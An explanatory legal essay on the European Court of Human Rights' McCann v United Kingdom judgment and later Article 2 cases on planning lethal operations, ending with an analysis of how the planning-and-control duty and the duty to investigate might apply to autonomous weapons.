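# McCann v United Kingdom and state responsibility for planning autonomous force

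## The Gibraltar shootings and the 1995 judgment

The European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) is the leading European judgment on a state's responsibility for how it plans an operation in which its agents kill. On 6 March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern coast, shot dead three members of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was using guns and bombs to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The soldiers thought the three were about to set off a car bomb, but there was no bomb in the car. The Court cleared the four soldiers who fired, but held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had organised the operation. Later judgments applied that reasoning to bombs, gas and police weapons, and lawyers now apply it to machines that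 use force autonomously.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the Court enforces, sets out the right to life. Its first paragraph requires the law to protect everyone's life. Its second allows for deaths that result from force, provided the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. Elsewhere the Convention lets states restrict rights such as privacy or free speech where that is "necessary in a democratic society". The Court read the word "absolutely" as setting a stricter test, under which force must be strictly proportionate to the aim. It also read the second paragraph as describing when a state may use force that might kill, which is narrower than a permission to kill deliberately.

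Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, permits some killing that human rights law forbids in peacetime. A soldier in a war may shoot an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment. Korff's *The right to life* (2006) notes that the Convention does not count deaths from lawful acts of war as violations. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2 (2025) explains that the Convention still applies in international armed conflicts, but that judges must read it against humanitarian law. Britain defended the Gibraltar shootings as protection of the public from unlawful violence, not as acts of war, so the Court applied the ordinary standard.

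An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Nobody used one in Gibraltar, where four soldiers decided to fire based on information that other people had given them.

### The operation

From at least the start of 1988, the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the IRA was planning an attack. They expected a car bomb on 8 March in the area where soldiers of the Royal Anglian Regiment assembled on Tuesdays for the changing of the guard. The British government sent Security Service officers and a team from the Special Air Service (SAS), an army special forces unit, to help the Gibraltar police commissioner. Officially, this was an arrest operation. The commissioner's order listed protecting life, foiling the attack and arresting the offenders as its aims, and the soldiers had rehearsed the arrest with the police.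 Their rules let them open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and that there was no other way to prevent it.

The briefing of 5 March took place at midnight. Security Service officers described a team of three: Daniel McCann, who had a conviction for possessing explosives; Sean Savage, whom they called an expert bomb-maker; and a third member, whom they later identified as Mairead Farrell, who had a conviction for causing explosions. They said the three would almost certainly carry weapons. They thought the team was unlikely to bring in a "blocking car", an empty vehicle to hold a parking space, because that would mean two trips across the border. They also thought a radio-controlled detonator far likelier than a timer. The police remembered hearing about both devices, but the soldiers, who gave evidence under letters, were sure that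 it would be radio and that any of the three might press the button if cornered. Soldier E, the SAS attack commander, called it a "button job".

Savage parked a white Renault in the assembly area at about 12.45 the next day, a Sunday. He took two or three minutes to get out, and an officer saw him fiddle with something between the seats. Nobody was certain who he was until about two o'clock. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot at about 2.30 and joined him, and all three stood looking at the car. After they moved away, Soldier G, the bomb-disposal adviser, spent less than two minutes examining the Renault from the outside. He noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb". He later explained that this was a term of art, meaning that there was every reason to think the car held a bomb and that nobody could rule one out.

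G's report had lost the word "suspect" by the time it reached the soldiers on the street. Soldier E thought G had confirmed their suspicion. Soldier A was a hundred per cent sure there was a bomb, and Soldier D understood from E that it was in the car. D could not remember anyone telling him that the three might have come without a bomb or without a detonator.

At 3.40 the commissioner signed control over to the military. The three were walking back towards the border, with the plain-clothes soldiers closing in behind them, when Savage turned off on his own. A police car stuck in traffic nearby put on its siren; its crew had received an urgent recall and did not know why. McCann looked round and his hand moved across his body. Soldier A thought he was reaching for the button and shot him in the back from about three metres, then shot Farrell, who seemed to be reaching for her handbag. Soldier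 B fired at both. A short distance away, Savage spun round, his right arm went down towards his pocket, and Soldiers C and D opened fire.

All four soldiers shot to kill, and kept shooting until they were sure that the suspect could not press a detonator. Eight bullets hit Farrell, five hit McCann and sixteen hit Savage. The soldiers' counts add up to 27 rounds, two fewer than the hits, and the Court did not comment on the difference. Some witnesses thought they saw McCann and Farrell with their hands up, or soldiers firing at them on the ground. The European Commission of Human Rights, which in those years established the facts before a case reached the Court, found no convincing support for that. But it found that the soldiers were probably still firing at Savage as he hit the ground or just after.

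None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the Renault held no explosives. But the plot was real. Police used keys from Farrell's handbag to trace a Ford Fiesta to a basement car park in Marbella. Two days after the shootings, a Spanish bomb squad opened the car and found a device with two timers and 64 kilograms of Semtex, with 200 rounds of ammunition packed around it.

### The claims that failed

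A Gibraltar inquest sat for nineteen days in September 1988, heard 79 witnesses and returned verdicts of lawful killing by nine to two. The families then sued the Ministry of Defence in Northern Ireland, but a minister issued certificates that blocked the claims. The European Commission of Human Rights found no violation, by eleven votes to six.

The families' most serious allegation was that Britain had planned to kill the three. They pointed to the choice of the SAS, whose soldiers are trained to shoot to kill, and to the failure to clear the streets around the Renault, which they argued made sense only if somebody knew the car contained no bomb. The Court required convincing evidence and considered the allegation "a series of conjectures". All nineteen judges agreed that there was no high-level plot, no hint from the briefing officers that the soldiers should kill, and no decision by the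 soldiers themselves to kill regardless of their instructions.

The judges also agreed that the inquest had been adequate, and this part of the judgment had a lasting influence. The Court reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing such killings. Article 2 therefore requires, by implication, "some form of effective official investigation" when state agents kill. Korff, who was counsel for the families, identifies this as the first statement of the duty to investigate. The families' own complaints about the inquest failed. They had objected that the jury came from a garrison town, that the Crown's lawyers saw witness statements in advance while theirs did not, and that ministerial certificates kept important evidence out. The Court replied that the families' lawyers had been able to cross-examine the key witnesses,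 including the people who planned the operation, and that the defects had not seriously hampered a thorough examination.

### How the Court found a violation

The test has two parts. The soldiers' use of force had to be strictly proportionate to the aim of protecting people, and the authorities had to have planned and controlled the operation so as to "minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force". The second part is the planning-and-control duty. The Court noted that the authorities had enough warning to give them ample time to prepare, though they would always be working from incomplete information.

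The Court dealt with the soldiers quickly. Their superiors had told them, in effect, that there was a bomb, that any of the three suspects could set it off with a button, and that they probably would if challenged. A person who believes this and sees a hand go to a pocket will think that shooting is the only way to save lives. The Court held that force may be justified where it rests on an honest belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time", even if the belief turns out to be wrong. It reasoned that a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on police and soldiers, perhaps endangering their lives and other people's.

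In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom (Application No. 5878/08)*, the European Court of Human Rights clarified in 2016 how good the reasons for a belief in self-defence must be. Judges must put themselves in the position of the person who fired, and they treat reasonableness mainly as evidence of whether the belief was honest. The Court had never accepted such a belief as honest and then found a violation because the reasons for it were poor. An honest belief is therefore very strong protection for the person who fired, and in practice much of the responsibility under Article 2 falls on whoever led them to that belief.

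The authorities planned to let the three IRA members into Gibraltar and arrest them only after all three were present and had parked a car, because an earlier arrest might leave too little evidence for a trial and might alert other members. The Court thought the danger to the people of Gibraltar plainly outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution. It had already ruled out that the authorities knew there was no bomb, so it concluded that those in charge had made "a serious miscalculation" by letting them in.

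Apart from the intention to attack, every key assumption from the briefing turned out to be false. The Court accepted that each had been possible given what Britain knew of the IRA, but objected that the authorities had made so little allowance for alternatives. The bomb was not due until Tuesday, so Sunday's visit might have been a reconnaissance. Two suspects strolling towards the border might not have been prepared to set off a bomb in the town centre. "Button job" was also too simple a description of the device. Dr Scott, a radio engineer called by the families, explained at the inquest that the operator would normally have to switch on the transmitter, switch on an encoder and then press a third button. The operator could leave the transmitter and encoder on, but would risk running down the batteries or setting off the bomb by bumping into someone in the street.

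The most serious failure was the handling of Soldier G's report. G was not an expert in explosives or radio communications, and the Court regarded his finding as closer to a statement that a bomb could not be ruled out. The soldiers heard it as a definite identification. They received a series of working hypotheses as certainties, which in the Court's view made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

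The soldiers' training made the certainty more dangerous, because men who keep shooting until the suspect is dead leave those who brief them no chance to correct a mistake. The Court therefore required "the greatest of care" in evaluating information before passing it on. It found that the soldiers' reflex lacked the caution that a democratic society expects of law enforcement, even against dangerous terrorists, and it attributed this failure to the authorities too. It contrasted the reflex with the police firearms guide attached to the commissioner's own order, which stressed each officer's personal responsibility for each shot. It was unclear whether anyone had taught the soldiers to consider wounding a suspect, because the ministerial certificates had stopped the inquest from examining their training.

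The Court based the violation on the three failures together: the decision at the border, the lack of allowance for error and the automatic shooting to kill. They do not seem equally important. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995), a law report published nine days after the judgment, opens with a one-sentence statement of the holding that mentions the intelligence and the training but not the border. That seems a fair reading, because the Court called the border decision only "a relevant factor" but linked the other two failures to each other.

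### Responsibility without a guilty soldier

The same shots could be excusable and still break the Convention because the Convention binds states. The European Court of Human Rights said explicitly that it was not assessing anyone's criminal responsibility. As the Court explains more generally in its later guide, it decides whether a state is responsible for what its agents do, not whether an individual is guilty.

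Another reason, specific to this case, is that the state knew more than its soldiers did. Soldier G knew he had only a suspicion, and the intelligence officers knew the radio detonator was an estimate. Soldier A knew neither of these things, and his belief was honest partly because the information reached him without those doubts. If his honesty could also excuse the officials who left them out, a government could make a killing lawful by briefing its soldiers badly. The families' lawyers had argued along these lines, conceding that the soldiers might well be acquitted at a criminal trial if they had honestly believed the false information. The Court wrote of "the authorities" throughout and did not name a negligent officer higher up. Its finding does not depend on any one person having been at fault.

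The families received no damages because the three had been intending to plant a bomb. Britain had to pay £38,700 towards their legal costs in Strasbourg, less what they had already received in legal aid.

### The nine dissenters

The minority, which included the Court's president, Rolv Ryssdal, and the British judge, Sir John Freeland, did not reject the planning-and-control duty. They agreed that the soldiers themselves had done nothing wrong, and they too examined the organisation of the operation, but they evaluated it differently. The narrow vote therefore reflected disagreement about the Gibraltar operation more than about the rule. The minority's view of the operation had support from the jury, which had watched the witnesses give evidence, and from the Commission, whose job was finding facts. The jury's verdict is the weaker support, because the jury gave no reasons and applied a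 looser test of reasonable force. The Commission's conclusion, reached by eleven votes to six, is harder to dismiss because the Commission had applied Article 2 itself.

The dissenting judges' general complaint was that the majority relied on hindsight. They argued that only the suspects knew what they intended, and had done their best to hide it. In their view, a decision was mistaken only if another course should have been preferred on the facts known at the time. Some of the majority's points are open to this objection. It judged McCann and Farrell unlikely to detonate anything while out walking, which is easier to say knowing that neither had a detonator. It also seems to have overstated the likelihood of a scouting trip by calling it "equally the possibility". Soldier F, the senior military adviser, had given evidence that intelligence reported the reconnaissance as already complete.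 But the objection does not apply to Soldier G's report, because he said "suspect" to the people running the operation that afternoon.

The dissenters argued that the police might not have had enough evidence to hold the three suspects at the border. Turning them back or releasing them would have shown the IRA what the authorities knew, and the same team or another could have tried again. This is a serious argument, and the majority's reply to it is short. But it is hard to reconcile with the dissenters' statement two paragraphs later that, once the car was parked, anything other than a worst-case assumption would have shown "a reckless failure of concern for public safety". If the authorities had to assume the worst at three in the afternoon, it is hard to see why they should not have done so at the border, before a bomb could get anywhere near the town. The dissenters' stronger point, which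 they barely used, was that suspects were hard to identify at the border. The military planners had expected to have 10 to 15 seconds to identify the people in each car, and Savage drove in without anyone recognising him. But the authorities had photographs, names and aliases, and had chosen not to slow the queue or involve the ordinary border police.

The dissenters' argument about the missing word "suspect" is the hardest for the majority to answer. They wrote that even if the soldiers had heard exactly what G meant, they would have had to act in the same way given the other signs that the car held a bomb, because the risk to the people of Gibraltar was enough to justify the response. They added that shooting to wound would have been highly dangerous, as a wounded suspect can still press a button.

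They may well be right about the last second before the shots. If, to use an invented figure, there was a 70 per cent chance of each of five things, and the five were independent, the chance of all of them being true would be about one in six. The five are a bomb in the car, a radio detonator, a transmitter on this particular suspect, a device set to fire at one press, and a signal that could reach the car from 1.4 kilometres away. One in six is far below Soldier A's hundred per cent, but when the bomb could kill or maim everyone in a car park, it is quite possibly enough to justify firing at a man whose hand has just gone to his pocket.

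The argument ignores everything that happened before the soldiers fired. If the authorities had allowed for their doubts throughout the operation, they might have sent a better expert to look at the car, told the soldiers how many steps a detonation would really take, or planned an approach that did not depend on reading one hand movement. The dissenters went through the majority's alternatives one by one and asked each time whether the authorities could safely have assumed the opposite of what they believed. The majority had required only that the authorities allow for the possibility that they were wrong.

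The dissenting judges also denied that the briefing had made the killings "almost unavoidable". They thought there was every possibility that the soldiers would have seized all three suspects without firing, had it not been for a stray police siren and the movements it may have caused. The inquest had heard that SAS soldiers had arrested terrorists in the great majority of past cases. The dissenters have the better argument here, and "almost unavoidable" is too strong. The majority had been more careful when discussing the border, where it described a fatal shooting as "a foreseeable possibility if not a likelihood". A duty to minimise the use of lethal force does not require a greater risk than that, because planners with ample warning can be expected to allow for accidents such as a siren in city traffic.

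## Later judgments on bombs, gas and police weapons

The Gibraltar vote was close and depended on the facts of the case, so it left open how much the planning-and-control duty would require in other situations. The Court has since been lenient with officials who had to improvise against someone else's violence, but much stricter with those who had time to prepare and chose the weapons themselves.

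### A hostage rescue in Cyprus

In *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights considered a police raid that killed both a hostage-taker and his hostage. On Christmas Eve 1993, in Paphos, Lefteris Andronicou was holding his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, in his ground-floor flat. He had beaten her and was armed with a double-barrelled shotgun. Police arrived in the morning and negotiated until nearly midnight. He told them that she could leave at five past midnight and that he would then kill himself. A doctor who knew him thought he meant to kill her too, and from about eleven she was screaming that he was going to kill her.

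The negotiations were disorganised. The officer who led them had never done so before, friends and relatives kept the telephone line busy, and Andronicou's employer threatened him with hunger and a beating. The police had the doctor put sedatives in the couple's food, but the food arrived at about eleven, too late for the sedatives to take full effect by midnight. The head of the assault team did not know about the sedatives.

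The plan was for a special police platoon to distract Andronicou with a telephone call, fire tear gas through the windows, break down the door and seize the couple. The planners rejected stun grenades and explosives for fear of hurting them, and told the officers to fire only if the hostage's life or their own were in danger. But the officers carried machine guns and had been trained to shoot to kill if anyone shot at them. When the door gave way, Andronicou shot the first officer in the shoulder and then shot Constantinou. The next officer in had heard only one shot, and believed that a colleague was dead and that the shotgun still held a cartridge. He and another officer fired 29 bullets in a room measuring 5 metres by 3.6. At least 25 hit Andronicou, who was no longer holding the shotgun. Two hit Constantinou and killed her.

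The European Commission of Human Rights had found a violation, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. It refused to compare other tactics with the benefit of hindsight, especially as the experts disagreed about them. It credited the police with negotiating until the last moment, treating the raid as a last resort and giving clear instructions about when to fire. It also defended the warning that Andronicou might have other weapons, because the officers had been told only that this possibility could not be ruled out. In Gibraltar, the soldiers had been told a suspicion as fact.

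Judge Palm, dissenting, objected to sending men with machine guns and shoot-to-kill training into a small, badly lit room. Judge Pekkanen, also dissenting, pointed out that the police had had more than twelve hours, and that the raid was the only plan they had really agreed on. The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument. The families had argued that the officers had no clear instructions for what to do if Andronicou was holding on to Constantinou. The Court never answered that argument, though the situation is one of the most predictable in a hostage rescue. It concluded only that nobody had shown the planning to be inadequate, so any doubt counted against the families.

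### Air strikes in Chechnya

The European Court of Human Rights gave Russia much less benefit of the doubt in two judgments of 24 February 2005 about its war against separatists in Chechnya. One of them, *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), dealt with the bombing of Katyr-Yurt, a village of 18,000 to 25,000 people. Early on 4 February 2000, a large group of fighters retreating from Grozny, the Chechen capital, entered the village. A Russian general called in jets that morning without specifying what they should carry. They carried unguided high-explosive bombs, apparently by default. These were the FAB-250 and FAB-500, which can do damage more than a kilometre away.

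At about three in the afternoon, after hours of bombing, villagers heard that the army was letting civilians out. Zara Isayeva's family left in a crowded minibus, and a bomb exploded near it, killing her son and three nieces. Russian investigators counted 46 dead civilians in the village, and the Court thought the true number might be significantly higher.

The Court accepted that Russia could use aircraft and artillery against an armed group of that size, but it condemned the lack of care for everyone else in the village. The commanders had expected the fighters, and may have lured them out of Grozny, but there was no evidence that anyone had warned the residents. The plan mentioned refugees, but there was no sign that anyone had worked out how long an evacuation would take, which roads people would use or how to help those who could not manage alone. Soldiers kept one of the two exits closed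 to civilians for at least part of the fighting. No document recorded an order to pause the bombing while people left, and the pilots' statements did not mention an evacuation corridor.

The Court unanimously found a violation. It held that the massive use of indiscriminate weapons stood "in flagrant contrast" with the aim of protecting lives. In 2010 it again condemned the use of bombs and artillery on the village, in a case that other residents brought, as Malinverni (2010) recalled in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Malinverni, Joined by Judges Rozakis and Spielmann*.

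The Court applied these peacetime standards to what was in practice a battle. Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency in Chechnya, and it had not derogated from the Convention, which means formally suspending some obligations during a war or emergency. The Court therefore judged the operation "against a normal legal background" and expected the same caution as from a law-enforcement body.

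The second judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Isayeva v. Russia, Yusupova v. Russia and Bazayeva v. Russia* (2005), is closer to the Gibraltar case because communication failed. On 29 October 1999 thousands of people left Grozny by a route they understood to be safe for civilians. Soldiers kept the roadblock at its end closed, and at about eleven a senior officer told the drivers to turn back. Two jets then attacked the road with twelve unguided missiles, each of which scatters several thousand pieces of shrapnel. The government admitted 16 civilian deaths, and the Red Cross reported about 25.

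The pilots said they had fired at two solitary trucks whose passengers were shooting at them. The Court did not believe that the road had been otherwise empty, and it doubted that anyone had attacked the planes. Even assuming an attack, it found a violation.

The evening before, the air controller had received a mission to stop heavy vehicles from taking supplies to Grozny. He did not know about the safe route, and apparently neither did the pilots. The soldiers at the roadblock had just sent a long column of refugees back down that road, but they did not alert the controller or the pilots. The pilots needed the controller's permission to fire, but he was in a control centre and could not see the road. The Court found that all this put the civilians at "a very high risk" of looking like targets.

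In Gibraltar, the people with the information passed it on without saying how uncertain it was, while in Chechnya they did not pass it on at all. The Court reasoned that whoever planned flights near that road should have known about the refugees. A pilot's ignorance therefore does not help the state if its soldiers at a roadblock a few kilometres away knew what was on the road.

The two Russian cases also differ from the Cyprus case in the evidence available to the Court. In Cyprus, a public inquiry had heard 72 witnesses and published 2,389 pages of minutes. Russia disclosed no operational plan in either case and cited no domestic rules on the army's use of force. The Court complained that this hampered its assessment. It then drew its conclusions from the documents it had, and counted the missing rules against Russia when it assessed proportionality.

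### Gas in a Moscow theatre

On 23 October 2002 more than 40 Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They booby-trapped the building and placed 18 suicide bombers among the audience. Early on 26 October the security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system, stormed the building and shot most of the bombers while they were unconscious. None of the bombs went off, and more than 730 hostages got out. But investigators had counted 129 dead hostages by the end of the year, and the gas was the main cause of death.

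In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights assessed the decision to storm the theatre separately from the rescue, and reached opposite conclusions about them. It accepted the decision to storm because an explosion would probably have killed all the hostages, their condition was getting worse, and the hostage-takers' demand that Russian troops leave Chechnya was unrealistic. Further talks might have freed a few more people, but nobody could know that.

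The choice of gas was harder to defend because it reached hostages and hostage-takers alike. The Court called the gas dangerous and "even potentially lethal", but thought it could make an explosion less likely and left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue was efficient. That chance of survival distinguished the gas from the bombs at Katyr-Yurt. It also distinguished the hostages from passengers in a hijacked airliner, which German law had briefly allowed the state to shoot down until the Constitutional Court rejected that law in 2006.

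The rescue was inefficient. The planners had prepared for gunshot and blast wounds, so they had sent the hospitals mostly surgeons, but the hospitals needed toxicologists. Heavy vehicles waiting to clear rubble got in the way of the ambulances. Most of the medics learned about the gas on the spot, from colleagues or from the victims' symptoms. The Court understood why the security service had kept its plan secret before releasing the gas, but saw no reason for it to stay silent afterwards. The longer people breathed the gas, the more of them would die, and the mass evacuation did not begin until at least an hour and twenty minutes after the release.

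Rescuers laid most of the unconscious hostages on their backs, a position in which they could choke. One bus had a single paramedic for 22 people in critical condition. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital next to the theatre took considerably fewer than planned. About 60 of those who died showed no trace of treatment when they reached hospital. The Court unanimously found one violation in the planning and conduct of the rescue and another in the investigation, whose investigators had never questioned most of the officials in charge.

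The Court reached different conclusions on the two halves of the case because it examined one more strictly than the other. It normally applies a rigorous test of absolute necessity, but said that it may depart from that test where the matter is far outside its expertise, the authorities are under tremendous time pressure, and they have minimal control of the situation. Because the hostage-takers controlled the inside of the theatre, the Court gave Russia a margin of appreciation on military and technical matters, meaning room for decisions that judges will not second-guess. It was stricter about events outside, where the authorities controlled the streets, had about two days to prepare and should already have had a general emergency plan. They had also assumed from the start that many hostages might be badly hurt, and the Court said that "the more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation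 to protect against it".

This approach also explains the other cases. At Katyr-Yurt the commanders had considered air strikes in advance and could have warned people, whereas in Paphos the police were reacting to a man with a gun. But the Court's distinction in the Moscow case is doubtful in one respect. It approved the use of gas because the hostages' survival depended on the rescue, and then found that the rescue had been badly prepared, though the same crisis team was responsible for both. If judges considered the two decisions together, releasing the gas without preparing to help the people it poisoned would look much less careful.

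Secrecy also helped Russia. It never revealed the formula of the gas and destroyed all the crisis team's papers, so nobody can tell when it chose the gas or how long it had to consider the side effects. The Court criticised the destruction of the papers under the duty to investigate. It might reasonably have counted the destruction against the decision to use the gas as well.

### Rules for police weapons

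Russia had no published rules for using the gas, but the European Court of Human Rights excused this because the crisis was so exceptional that rules would probably have been of little use. The Court does not make the same allowance for routine policing, where it noted that lax rules on lethal weapons can violate Article 2 by themselves.

In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), police officers fired repeatedly at a fleeing driver, who survived. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation because Greece had not given the officers clear rules on firearms. In *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005), after military police had shot dead two unarmed conscripts on the run, the Court required states to train officers to judge whether firing is absolutely necessary, not merely whether the regulations allow it. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), it found a violation because security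 forces had used tank guns, grenade launchers and flame-throwers on a school in Beslan, and such weapons could not spare the hostages inside.

In *Fraisse and Others v. France* (2025), the Court applied these ideas to a weapon that French police forces had used for years. Rémi Fraisse, 21, died in October 2014 during clashes at the site of a planned dam at Sivens, in southern France. A gendarme, a member of France's militarised police, had thrown an explosive grenade in the dark, and it went off against Fraisse's back. French judges closed the criminal case without a trial. The Court accepted the investigation but found that France had violated Article 2, because of gaps in the rules on such weapons and failings in how the authorities had prepared and supervised the operation.

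The judgment requires rules precise enough for officers to use force by degrees, and especially strict rules for a weapon as dangerous as this grenade. It also requires proper command at the scene, but the civil authority, which supervises the use of force against crowds under French law, had no representative there when Fraisse died. Unlike the gas in Moscow, the grenade was standard equipment, so France had had plenty of time to write rules for it.

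### Force used abroad

All of these deaths occurred on the territory of the state that used the force. Under the Convention, states owe rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", which usually means within their borders. The Court has extended this to foreign territory that a state controls, and to people in the hands of its agents, such as prisoners. People killed abroad by a missile or bomb do not fit easily into either category. In 2001, in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others*, the Court declined to examine NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were not within the respondent states' jurisdiction.

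In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court took a similar view of the five-day war of August 2008. It held that Russia controlled neither the area nor the people in it while armies were fighting for control in a "context of chaos". Deaths from shelling and bombing in those five days therefore fell outside the planning-and-control duty, however careless the planning. The Court still held that Russia had a duty to investigate the deaths and had failed to do so.

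It is odd that Russia had to answer for bombing its own village in Chechnya but not for bombing a Georgian one. Officers also often choose the target of an air strike days ahead, so chaos is a poor description of such attacks, though it may fit soldiers exchanging fire in a street.

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025) the Court moved some way towards accepting that objection. It held that Russia's military attacks in Ukraine came within Russia's jurisdiction from 2014 until 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. This included attacks on places that Russian forces did not hold. The Court reasoned that Russia had planned these attacks strategically, over years, to take control of Ukrainian territory and people, which was the opposite of chaos. It distinguished the Georgian case without overruling it.

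Planning a strike in advance can therefore help to bring it within the Court's jurisdiction, and a government can no longer avoid this just by showing that fighting was going on. But the reasoning depends heavily on the campaign's scale and its aim of seizing control, so it does not settle whether a single planned strike abroad, such as a drone attack on one suspect, would be covered. Even where the Court has jurisdiction, humanitarian law means that the policing standard Russia failed at Katyr-Yurt would not apply to a strike on an enemy position in an international war.

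## Applying the judgment to autonomous weapons

In the cases so far, a person chose when to use force. The Court's nearest precedents for autonomous weapons concern mines and tripwires, which go off when somebody touches them, without anyone deciding to harm that person.

### Mines and tripwires

The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) deals with the border that East Germany fortified in 1961 to stop its people leaving. The country's leaders ordered guards to arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, to "annihilate" them, and a 1967 service instruction gave minelayers the same aim. German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, and another group counted 938. Heinz Kessler, a former defence minister, was convicted over seven deaths, five of them caused by mines. The border also had what officials called automatic-fire systems. These were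 fragmentation mines fixed to the fence and triggered by a tripwire, not robot guns as the name suggests, according to Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law.

The border's former commander, Klaus Dieter Baumgarten, later told the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, that the mined zones had warning signs and high fences and that people knew the danger. Brehm remarks that supporters of automated sentry guns use strikingly similar arguments. But the border system included no judgement about the person crossing. The Court objected to the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the devices and to the categorical orders given to the guards. It found the deaths in no sense absolutely necessary, because the shootings and explosions neither protected anyone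 from violence nor served to make a lawful arrest.

Streletz is weaker authority than it first appears. The applicants, three former East German leaders, complained that Germany had convicted them of acts that were not crimes at the time. The Court discussed the right to life only in rejecting that complaint. It also considered the devices and the guards' orders together, so the judgment does not settle how it would have treated the devices alone.

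In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 2 to a minefield. Turkish soldiers had mined a security zone around their station, on land where villagers grazed their animals. Nine-year-old Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the zone and lost a leg. The army had put up warning signs and two rows of barbed wire, and had told the villagers about the mines. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the soldiers, but it found a violation because the precautions did not keep children out. In *Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), the government denied laying the mines near a village. The Court thought this made no difference, because the authorities knew about the mines but had not cleared them, marked and sealed off the area, or properly warned the residents.

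By contrast, the Court found no violation in a later Turkish case, *Sarıhan v. Turkey*. In *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017), the blog Strasbourg Observers criticised the judgment as far too brief. According to the post, a 12-year-old shepherd was playing with a mine when it exploded, in a minefield 150 metres from his village. The field had barbed wire and warning signs, and the village mayor had passed on regular warnings. Two soldiers manned a watch post but could not see the whole field. These precautions were not much better than those in the earlier Turkish case, so the standard for fencing off a dangerous device is not very clear and not always very high.

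A tripwire resembles an autonomous weapon in that people set the conditions for using force in advance, and the device then applies force to whoever meets them. But a tripwire reacts to anyone who touches it, so the only way to protect children is to keep them away. A weapon with cameras and software that classifies what they record might spare a child, and if it were reliable enough, it would solve the problem of the Turkish pasture.

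It would not solve the problem of the East German border, where the devices killed the people they were meant to kill. Brehm points out that the right to life belongs to everyone, including people who are somewhere they should not be. Outside the fighting in a war, she argues, a state's agents need good reason to think that the particular person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. She cites shootings along the buffer zone in Cyprus, where the Court did not accept that ignoring a warning, appearing to carry a weapon or wearing an enemy uniform removed the need for that assessment.

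Software may be able to recognise a uniform without being able to tell whether the person wearing it is a threat. Brehm quotes an engineer discussing a sentry gun for the border between the two Koreas: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But a North Korean soldier who walked across that border in June 2015 was defecting.

### From launch to the use of force

In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a master's project published by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Amanda Musco Eklund worked out what Article 2 would require of autonomous weapons. She starts from the planning-and-control duty. A soldier can judge at the last second whether force is absolutely necessary, but an autonomous weapon may use force some time after its launch, when nobody is making that judgement. The planners therefore have to make a judgement beforehand that will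 still hold when the weapon fires. Musco Eklund expects the Court to demand more of the planning for these weapons than it does when a state sends people.

An honest belief that force was necessary excused the soldiers in Gibraltar, but Musco Eklund doubts that the Court could apply this idea to a machine. A government might answer that the operator, or the military as a whole, held the honest belief. She thinks the Court would probably reject this, because the belief must be reasonable in the circumstances at the relevant time. Suppose an operator launches a weapon at noon, believing that only gunmen are in a building. If the gunmen leave and a family moves in before the weapon fires at three, the operator's belief is out of date. Musco Eklund allows for an exception if the operator can supervise the weapon, intervene, and understand the scene well enough to form a new belief.

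This is persuasive, but delay is only part of the difficulty. An artillery shell also lands a few seconds after the gunner decides to fire, and that hardly makes the gunner's belief irrelevant. The greater problem is that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know that the victim exists. Soldier A believed something about the man in front of him, but the operator may believe only something general, for example that anyone carrying a rifle in a certain street is an attacker. That would be true even if the weapon fired two seconds after launch. Supervision helps only if the supervisor considers the actual person in time to stop the weapon, and then a human is close to making the decision anyway.

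If Musco Eklund is right, a state could be liable for a machine's mistake when the same mistake by a soldier would be excusable. This difference may be fair even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, because the excuse exists partly to protect the lives of police and soldiers, and a machine has no life to lose. Brehm adds that sending a machine in place of officers removes the danger to them, which is often the main justification for shooting. But bystanders may still be in danger, and the Court requires safeguards only against "avoidable" accidents. It might decide that a rare error by a carefully tested weapon was not avoidable. Musco Eklund's conclusion is therefore likely for weapons that nobody supervises, but less certain than her wording suggests.

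Article 2 permits force in defence of "any person", and Musco Eklund infers that protecting the weapon itself is not a permitted aim. A soldier under fire may shoot back in self-defence, but a robot would need another justification, such as danger to people nearby.

Finally, states have a duty to investigate, and the investigation must be able to establish what happened, whether the force was justified and who was responsible. Musco Eklund argues that this may be impossible for weapons that use machine learning, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data and can be hard to explain afterwards. States must provide the means for a proper investigation but need not guarantee its result. Where the authorities alone know most of the facts, the Court may also expect them to give a convincing explanation for a death, and it would not be enough to say that the software classified the person as a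 target.

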